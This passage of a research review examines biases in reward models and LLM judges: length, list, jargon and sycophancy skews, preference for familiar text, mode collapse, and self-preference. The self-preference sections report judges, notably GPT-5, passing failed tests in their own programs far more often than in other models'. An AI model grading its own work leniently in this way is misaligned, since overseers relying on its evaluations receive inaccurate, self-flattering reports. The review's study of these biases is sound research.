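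The size of an edit also affects how many answers change. On one medical triage question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with paraphrases that alter a matching share of tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice this way, the targeted edit had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests. The comparison can still detect strong effects. When one model was asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of its answers.

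These experiments concern language models' answers, but the same control would work for reward scores. It suits properties such as gender better than familiarity, because a paraphrase usually changes familiarity too. If a scorer reacts strongly to familiar wording, the control would also show a large effect, which could hide the effect being studied. Yang and colleagues also warn that a result no larger than the control's does not prove the property has no effect.

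### Checking the scores against human choices

A treatment effect measures how much a property changes the score, but not how much it should. Readers may prefer an answer because it is a list, for example. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between the same pairs of answers that the models scored. They tested five properties: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to have more of the property, and then rewrote that version to undo the change. The test compared the two rewrites. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

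The study uses two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the property.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

A model and people can have the same skew and still disagree on every pair. If people choose the flattering answer in only the first five of ten pairs and the model scores it higher in only the last five, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

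Four reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Their strongest preference was for lists, at 89.5%, but people liked lists about as much, and miscalibration was only about 13%. Three LLM judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

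However, the human choices are a noisy standard. The study's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. The annotators averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The majority's choice on a single pair of either kind therefore means little, and even an excellent scorer would often differ from it. The annotators agreed more on lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), though the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves. Comparisons of skew are less vulnerable to this noise because they average over many pairs.

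Some of the skew probably comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the property, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the models further to prefer the chosen response. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each property. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

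| Property | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The models' preference for lists already matched people's, and retraining may have overcorrected it.

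The design of the training pairs makes overcorrection likely. The property always appears in the response that annotators had already rejected, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of a worse answer. To teach the model to ignore the property, the pairs would also need to include good answers that have it.

### Regression on labelled features

Researchers can avoid rewriting altogether by labelling many features of existing texts and estimating their effects together. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, in a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs. They then fitted

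score = constant for the pair + Σ β × (1 if the text has the feature, otherwise 0) + error

Each β estimates how much a feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the constant absorbs any amount the prompt adds to both scores. For one open reward model, the coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 before training on this dataset and 2.09 afterwards. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but stayed positive, so the model still rewarded eloquence.

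These estimates control only for labeled properties. If eloquent answers are also more accurate and accuracy has no label, the estimated effect of eloquence will include some of the effect of accuracy. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

For measuring the effect of familiarity, regression has the advantage of using original texts, which no rewriter has made more alike. The surprise score could be one of the features, and it needs no labeller. But clear, correct answers may also tend to be predictable, so the regression would need good measures of clarity and correctness to separate their effects from familiarity's.

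## Whether scores favour familiar text

Common words are the smallest pieces of familiar text, and Christian and colleagues had already obtained scores for thousands of them in their search for "the greatest thing ever". They used exhaustive token search, which covers every possible one-token answer, so the ranking does not depend on which answers a researcher thought to try. The method also involves no rewriting, so it introduces no off-target changes.

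### Common words

Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of which were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. They gave each one prompts asking for the "greatest", the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, in one word. They then tested whether the logarithm of a word's frequency in a published count of written and spoken English predicted its score.

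More frequent words usually scored higher. But positive words tend to be more common in English than negative ones, and they are also better answers to a question asking for the best thing ever. The researchers therefore repeated the regression with each word's sentiment rating as a second predictor. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more frequent words scored significantly higher (p < 0.05).

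| Prompt | Frequency alone | With sentiment held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst" | 7 | 8 |

Without the control, frequency alone overstates the effect for "best", because common words tend to be positive and score higher for it, and understates the effect for "worst", where the good answers are negative words, which are rarer. Christian and colleagues conclude that the effect survives the control. That is fair for "worst", but only two models still showed the effect for "best". Five showed it for "greatest", even though the models scored words very similarly for the two prompts, which suggests that many of the slopes lie close to the significance threshold. A count of significant slopes also doesn't show how large the effect is.

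The scores do not simply follow word frequency. One Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to "felicity" and "sonder", a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012. When the researchers instead ranked answers by their probability under fine-tuned language models, common openers such as "The" and "A" ranked too high. They also searched for longer answers by swapping tokens to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring results was a highly unpredictable text that began "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**".

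Christian and colleagues compare the frequency effect to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things more as they see them more often. They suggest that the preference comes from pretraining, when the language model learned which tokens are common. The comparison is loose, because experiments on people can vary how often they see the same thing, while the regression compares different words. For example, "life" and "stapler" are both fairly neutral in sentiment, but "life" is both the better answer and the more common word.

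Christian and colleagues checked the reward models' overall rankings against 1.8 million comparisons they collected from a website where visitors rank things such as "Universe" and "Sliced bread". Adding human ratings like these to the frequency regression would show whether the models score common words higher than people think they deserve.

The group's later work on inherited values gives some support for leakage. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how the ten models' rankings differed. But they compared words about achievement with words about relationships, and their result explains differences between model families rather than a tendency the families share. Measuring the frequency slope at successive points in reward training would test for leakage more directly.

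One-word answers also leave out most of what makes prose familiar, such as stock phrases and the order of points. A word's frequency in English is also different from its predictability as an answer. For example, "of" is one of the most common English words, but it is a very unlikely answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

### Whether the labels already favour it

Leakage from pretraining is one possible source of a preference for familiar text. Another is the labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the name typicality bias for a tendency of annotators to favour text that is typical of its kind. They expect it on psychological grounds, since people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and look less critically at what fits their expectations. Their model of the reward is

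reward = true quality + α × log p(response | prompt) + noise

where p is the probability that a language model gave the response before any fine-tuning. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward. This is the scorer that mixes quality with familiarity, with a language model supplying the measure of familiarity.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, whose annotators rated each response for correctness and separately for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the difference in average log-probability per token (the surprise score with its sign reversed) predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of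 0.07.

The effect on choices is moderate. One standard deviation of the difference in surprise is about 0.6. When two responses differ by that much, the more predictable one has a 59% to 60% chance of being judged more helpful, compared with 50% for an unbiased annotator. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the change from one standard deviation below zero to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and correctness as a second predictor, α was slightly smaller, at 0.46 and 0.49.

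Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A predictable response may be clearer or better organised, and an annotator would be right to rate it as more helpful for that reason. The regression also did not control for length. The first few tokens are the hardest to predict, so longer responses tend to have lower average surprise. If annotators also found fuller responses more helpful, length accounts for some of the 0.57.

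Zhang and colleagues looked at four more preference datasets with a cruder measure, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was also the more probable one. This share ranged from about 52% to 62%, depending on the dataset and on which of five language models supplied the probabilities. One dataset has labels from GPT-4 rather than from people, and its rates were as high as most, so human psychology can't be the whole explanation. The rates don't control for quality, so careful annotators would produce the same pattern if good answers are usually more predictable than bad ones.

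HelpSteer gives some reason to think labels favour familiar text by more than its correctness explains. A reward model that fits such labels will learn the same preference.

### From a lean to a stock answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias helps explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained language models to give nearly the same answer every time. In their example, five requests to a model for a joke about coffee all produce the one in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

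Their argument starts from the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. With the reward above, the best possible trained model satisfies

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the original model is three times as likely to tell the mugging joke as another joke of equal quality. If γ is 2, the trained model is nine times as likely to tell the mugging joke as the other one. This happens even if the reward model reproduces its labels perfectly.

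How large γ is in practice is less certain than the estimate of α suggests. The α in the formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole response, but the regression on HelpSteer used the average per token. If the reward contains 0.57 times the average, then for responses of T tokens the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57/(βT). Take β = 0.1 and the two jokes again:

| Reading of α = 0.57 | γ | Odds of the likelier joke |
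|---|---|---|
| Applies to total log-probability | 6.7 | about 1,600 to 1 |
| Applies to the average, 10-token jokes | 1.57 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Applies to the average, 100-token jokes | 1.06 | 3.2 to 1 |

The second reading matches what Zhang and colleagues measured. On that reading, when two answers differ in probability by a given factor, the bias matters if they are one-line answers and hardly at all if they are long. Long answers can differ by much larger factors, so some sharpening would remain, but the HelpSteer estimate does not show that typicality bias is strong enough to cause the collapse on its own.

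Their remedy is to ask the language model for several responses with a probability for each, without changing the reward model. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with a direct request, which means the trained models could still produce the other jokes.

### One model as writer and judge

If labels favour familiar text, training on preferences should make a model favour it more. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this on LLM judges in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Both families start with a base model, which goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO). OLMo-2 has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model from each stage wrote 20 very short stories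 for each of ten prompts, and later judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

The models did write more predictable stories after training. When the other family's base model scored the stories for surprise, those from OLMo-2's trained stages scored 7% to 9% lower than those from its base model, and those from Zephyr's trained stages scored 24% to 25% lower. Nik Khah and Bahreini first had to correct an error in this measure. A story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 because its first token had no context and no later tokens brought the average down. They fixed this by placing the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

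A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to judge, so the researchers showed it two stories labelled A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better. They then measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They ran both orders of the stories and averaged the results.

Before any preferences were interpreted, each judge was tested on whether it could do the task at all. It was shown pairs containing an intact story and the same words in random order, and it passed if it picked the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs. Without this test, a judge that was only learning to judge during training could appear to be acquiring a bias.

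They then fitted, for each judge,

probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge tends to favour the more predictable story when length is held fixed. The table gives b in percentage points per unit of surprise score, for the question of which story is better.

| Judge | Picks intact story when asked for "better" | Picks intact story when asked for "more creative" | b for "better" |
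|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −5.7 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | −4.8 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −6.4 |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −6.9 |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | +2.4 |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | +2.3 |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | +7.6 |

OLMo-2's judges slightly favoured predictable stories from the start, and training barely changed this. If anything, Zephyr's judges favoured less predictable ones. Only the interval for OLMo-2's base model excludes zero.

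With ten prompts, a real change could have gone unnoticed, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated how large it could be. On a pair with an average difference in surprise, training could have moved a judge's choice towards the predictable story by at most 2.7 percentage points (a one-sided 95% bound). On the pairs with the largest differences, the bound is about 5 points. OLMo-2's base judge had a total lean of about 2.6 points on an average pair, so training could have doubled that lean and stayed within the bound.

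The judges did change in other ways. Under the same question, Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled between the base model and DPO, and OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones also more than doubled by its final stage. The study was therefore sensitive enough to detect some changes in the judges' preferences.

### Asking for the "more creative" story

Every trained judge failed the competence check when asked about creativity, which seems an obvious question for testing a preference for predictable writing. Both base models passed. Most of the trained judges answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge instead chose the scrambled words over the story 87% of the time, with nearly all of its probability on the two permitted letters. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

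They traced the failure to the word "creative". Changing it to "better" raised the two SFT judges' results from 47% and 13% to 97% and 88%, whereas putting the question in each model's usual chat format made little difference. The original "better" question contained the grammatical error "the more better response", but both SFT judges also passed when it was corrected.

Passing the check shows only that the judges can tell a story from incoherent text. When judging which of two stories was "better", they picked the one that answered the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. Their preferences are therefore a poor measure of whether a story does what the prompt asked.

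### When predictable stories are better

Each pair in the main experiment compared stories from two different training stages. Models from later stages write more predictable stories, so a judge that favours predictability would make much the same choices as one that favours later-stage models. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the regression on longer stories, the small negative slopes of OLMo-2's DPO and final judges became slightly positive. The researchers therefore make no claim about whether the judges prefer more or less predictable stories, only about how much training could have changed that preference.

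A cleaner test would compare pairs of stories from a single writer that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of producing such pairs with Zephyr's final model. Asking the model for a story to which it would assign a low probability had no measurable effect on surprise. Sampling more randomly raised the surprise score by 0.77 on average, but one resulting story had a river that is shown on a map, then missing from it, then erased. Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories gave a smaller difference, and two of the four that the researchers read had serious breaks in logic.

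The two researchers rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six pairs. This sample is too small to prove much, but it illustrates a problem for every result in this area. Odd sentences in text written by language models are often mistakes, so a scorer that gives unpredictable text lower scores may be detecting mistakes. If a test doesn't hold quality fixed, this will look like bias.

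### How the findings fit together

HelpSteer's labels favour predictable responses, but training hardly moved the judges towards predictable stories. Near an even choice, the labels' α of 0.57 corresponds to a lean of about 14 percentage points per unit of surprise. The largest bound on what training added to any judge's lean is 6.9 points per unit. If responses and stories are comparable at all, these judges acquired at most half of the lean in HelpSteer's labels.

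The HelpSteer and judge-study results may not conflict. HelpSteer consists of assistants' answers, while the judges scored flash fiction. The HelpSteer estimate controls for correctness but not length, and the judge study controls for length but not quality. The judge study also gives a narrower interval for the change during training than for the overall lean toward or away from familiar text. For OLMo-2's final judge, the interval for the total slope runs from −18 to +3 points per unit, which includes the HelpSteer value.

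If a model already favoured familiar text before preference training, that would fit both the frequency effect and the lack of growth in the judges' preference. Christian and colleagues' leakage explanation predicts something like this, and OLMo-2's base judge already leaned towards predictable stories. Zephyr's base judge did not, so the explanation would have to vary by model family.

None of these three studies tested a reward model with a scoring layer on full-length answers while holding both quality and length fixed. Together they make a modest preference for familiar text plausible, especially where answers are short or about equally good, but they do not support the claim that scores depend mainly on familiarity.

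### Familiar facts

An answer's content can also be familiar. Suppose a user asks for a version of "the early bird catches the worm" that recommends sleeping late. One answer follows the instruction, and the other explains the usual proverb. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) used the term "familiar knowledge bias" for a preference for answers like the second, which repeat well-known material instead of doing what the user asked.

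The test has only 12 pairs, each shown in both orders. Among the models of the time, GPT-4o chose correctly in 95.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 45.8%. Four reward models ranged from 33.3% to 91.7% (4 to 11 of the 12 pairs). The better ones made few errors, and the spread is too wide to support a general statement about reward models.

Park and colleagues also built training pairs to counter such biases, in which the bad response looks good but contains serious errors. Training one reward model on these pairs raised its accuracy across the six biases they tested from 71.3% to 77.5%. On familiar knowledge, however, it judged only 7 pairs correctly, down from 11. A drop of four pairs could be due to chance, but they acknowledge that their training data may not cover every bias.

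### Typical images

Larger effects appear in scorers for text-to-image models. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, borrow the idea of a prototype from psychology, where a robin is considered a more typical bird than a penguin. A scorer has a prototypicality bias if it rates a typical but wrong image at least as high as a correct but less typical one.

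Roy and colleagues built 45,400 pairs of images, each with one image that matches a prompt and one that doesn't, and had people judge 900 of the pairs. For example, one prompt describes a pondside scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach, while the incorrect one shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. The table gives the percentage of judged pairs in which each scorer rated the correct image higher. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are reward models trained on human preferences, and GPT-5 was instructed to judge only correctness.

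| Scorer | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority choice) | 91 | 82 |
| PickScore | 32 | 31 |
| HPSv2 | 25 | 38 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 54 |

A third group of pairs, about people and social stereotypes, gave similar results. A scorer that overlooked the branch and had no preference between cats and cockroaches would be right about half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse, so something made them favour the wrong image. Picture quality is an unlikely cause, since two automatic measures of it gave almost equal averages for the correct and incorrect images. The results for ImageReward and GPT-5 are harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues count ties as errors, which penalises a judge that often gives both images the same mark, and a scorer that missed the small details would also be right about 50% of the time.

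The typical image is the wrong one in every pair, which limits what the benchmark can show about a remedy. Roy and colleagues trained their own scorer, ProtoScore, on 12,000 of these pairs, and it reached 95% on animals and 98% on objects, well above the human score for objects. It may have learned to check details, such as the number of branches, or simply to prefer less typical subjects, such as cockroaches over cats. Testing it on pairs in which the typical image is correct would show which.

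## Whether judges favour writing like their own

An LLM judge sometimes grades text it wrote, for example when a developer uses one model both to answer test questions and to grade the answers. The judge can usually predict such text easily. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models.

There are three main explanations for a judge's preference for its own text. The judge may recognise the text and favour it for that reason. The preference should then be weaker for text it doesn't recognise as its own. Alternatively, the judge may favour any text it finds predictable, in which case the preference should disappear when it compares its own text with equally predictable text by others. Or the judge's answers may really be better, so that the preference is correct and not a bias. Those answers should then also score higher on an independent standard.

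### Choices grouped by predictability

The predictability explanation goes back to the first version, from 2024, of Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. In one pair, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The human voter preferred the direct list, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own answer.

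GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues measure bias as the difference between these rates. GPT-4's was 0.52, the largest of the eight models.

This measure can overstate bias because people's votes contain mistakes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose it was really better in 92% of them and people picked the worse answer 5% of the time. Then 38% of the votes for the other model would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with only 62% of those votes, but with more than 99% of the votes for GPT-4, so its measured bias would be 0.37.

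To look for the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, which is lower when the judge finds the text more predictable. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and counted the judge's choices in each group. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, and the two exceptions were small models, Dolly and StableLM. Since judges also tended to find their own answers more predictable, the researchers suggest that self-preference is a preference for familiar text.

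The explanation remains untested for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because its perplexities were not available. It fits a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant judge badly, because that model favoured predictable text more than people did but slightly underrated its own answers.

### Own text among the most predictable answers

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge answers against yes-or-no criteria. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is whether a program passes a particular test, so running the program gives the correct verdict.

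Their measure starts from criteria that an answer fails and asks how often the judge wrongly passes them:

ratio = share of failures passed in the judge's own answers / average share of failures passed in unrelated models' answers

The ratio divides how often a judge marks its own programs' failed tests as passed by how often it does so for unrelated models' programs. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone gets a ratio of 1. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as judge marked 128 of these (38.0%) as passed. Its average for unrelated models' programs was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78, and Gemma 3 12B's was 0.97. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it made very few mistakes about other models' programs.

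Strong models' failures also tend to be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 209 tests that both models' programs failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5.5 times as often (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8).

For nine judges with open weights, the researchers also sorted answers by perplexity and asked each judge whether it had written each answer. The table gives the ratios with 95% confidence intervals. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding commas. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and because many of its criteria are subjective, the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the standard.

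| Answers included | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable quarter | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) |
| Own answers the judge claims | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) |
| Own answers the judge does not claim | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratios in the first row would all be about 1. The ratio is clearly higher for LiveCodeBench but barely above 1 for HealthBench, and there is no self-preference on IFEval in this group. The comparison also does not hold predictability completely fixed, because a quarter of all answers is a broad group and the judge's own answers may lie at its most predictable end. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a useful comparison.

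The other two rows fit the recognition explanation, especially for code. But a judge might claim programs as its own because they look correct to it. Those would also be the programs whose faults it misses, so the ratio would be higher for claimed programs even if recognition had no effect on the verdicts.

Changing the stated author gives more direct evidence. In one comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own work an average score of 5.16 when it was correctly labelled and 4.60 when it was falsely attributed to another model. A label can therefore shift a score, but this result doesn't show how often judges recognise their own text when it is unlabelled. In another experiment, judges scored selections that models had made, which removed cues from writing style. Each model's selections still had a distinctive pattern, which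 should have been most familiar to that model, but self-preference was not significant after the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges.

### Answers from the same family

A judge may also favour text from other models in its own family, such as Llama or Qwen. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four families. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge saw text that it had written.

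Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, because comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would confuse bias with quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support and the others 50.1%, but it seemed unbiased only because Yi's answers were the weakest.

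| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge (%) | Average support from other judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

The average difference is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Bias towards whichever answer came first probably reduced this difference, because judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the analysis counts those pairs as ties.

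Controlling for human verdicts on 248 pairs did not reduce the effect. These verdicts are a rough check on quality, since the two annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

Controlling for predictability reduced judges' preference for answers from their own family. In a regression that already included quality, style and length, coming from the judge's own family raised an answer's log-odds of support by 0.299. Adding the difference in log-probability between the two answers reduced this effect by 61%, to 0.116, which was still statistically significant. In an otherwise even comparison, this lowers the answer's chance of winning from 57% to 53%.

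Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect. Similar training could make a related model's answers both easier to predict and closer to the judge's standard of quality, without one causing the other. The measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer, so some of the remaining effect could come from predictability.

Judges do not always favour models from their own family either. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, the two Llama 4 judges were less likely to overlook failures in each other's HealthBench answers than in those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78.

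### Questions with checkable answers

Researchers can tell whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer when the question has a known correct answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They measured bias using only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

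On the mathematics questions, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On the factual questions, it made this mistake 73% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's own answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, the judge's own answer is right 96 times and the judge always chooses it. In the other four pairs, it chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. In total it chooses its own answer about 99.4 times, and is right in 96.5% of those cases. A judge can therefore be reliable overall and still be poor at catching its own mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that letting judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this problem.

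Even the 86% figure does not show that authorship matters. A question that the judge answered wrongly is probably one on which it would also misjudge other models' answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and keeping the better answer it competed against:

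excess self-preference = P(judge chooses its own bad answer) − P(judge chooses another model's bad answer)

They applied this to the methods of four earlier studies. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the bad answer came from another model, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. A panel of other language models had decided which answer was better.

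| Judge size (parameters) | Chooses its own worse answer (%) | Excess self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose its own worse answer half the time, but it chose other models' worse answers just as often, as a judge that was guessing would. The largest judge chose its own worse answer less often, 22.3% of the time, but more than half of that error rate was specific to its own answers.

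This helps to explain why Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate three strong language models gave them. This is useful when the judge is competent. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, but the strong models did so in 54.5%, so it showed no self-preference. For smaller judges, however, the measure counts guessing as bias. The score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 2.1 for the 14-billion one. A judge that guesses picks its own answers half the time, so if the smallest model's answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, guessing alone would produce a score of 42.

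In a separate experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Self-preference in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting removes cues that a judge could use to recognise its own writing, but it also changes how predictable the text is, so the result fits both explanations.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as nearly equal in quality. They also subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that left out the judge's own answers. Among 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference than the others, and sometimes showed more.

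The self-preference that remains after these controls could still come from a mistaken belief. Suppose a judge believes that Jupiter has the most known moons and has answered "Jupiter", while another model has answered "Neptune". The correct answer is Saturn. The judge will probably choose "Jupiter" over "Saturn" but reject "Neptune" when it is compared with "Saturn", so it will show excess self-preference even if it does not recognise its own text and finds both wrong answers equally predictable. Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's controls for the difficulty of the question, but not for the judge's particular error. A stricter test would use an answer from another model that makes the same mistake.

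### Reward models and the styles of language models

A reward model with a scoring layer outputs only a score, so it has no answers of its own to favour. It could still favour the style of a particular language model, such as its base model or one that wrote much of its training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2.

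Their measure of style starts with the log-probability that a language model m gives an answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte, and counting bytes makes models with different tokens comparable. They then subtract the median of the same quantity for the other language models in a panel of ten:

relative likelihood under m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other models

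The subtraction is meant to remove predictability that all the models share. Suppose a stock answer scores −0.15 under Qwen2.5-7B and a median of −0.15 under the other models, so its relative likelihood is 0. An unusual answer scores −0.30 under Qwen and a median of −0.40 under the others, so its relative likelihood is 0.10. The unusual answer counts as more typical of Qwen's style, even though it is less predictable under Qwen than the stock answer.

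Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 answers, two for each of 2,400 prompts, from a dataset of text by 24 language models. For each reward model, they calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the answers' relative likelihood under each of the ten language models. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the order of the answers. The last column of the table gives the average absolute value of the ten correlations.

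| Reward model | Correlation for Qwen2.5-7B | Correlation for its own base model | Lowest of the ten | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
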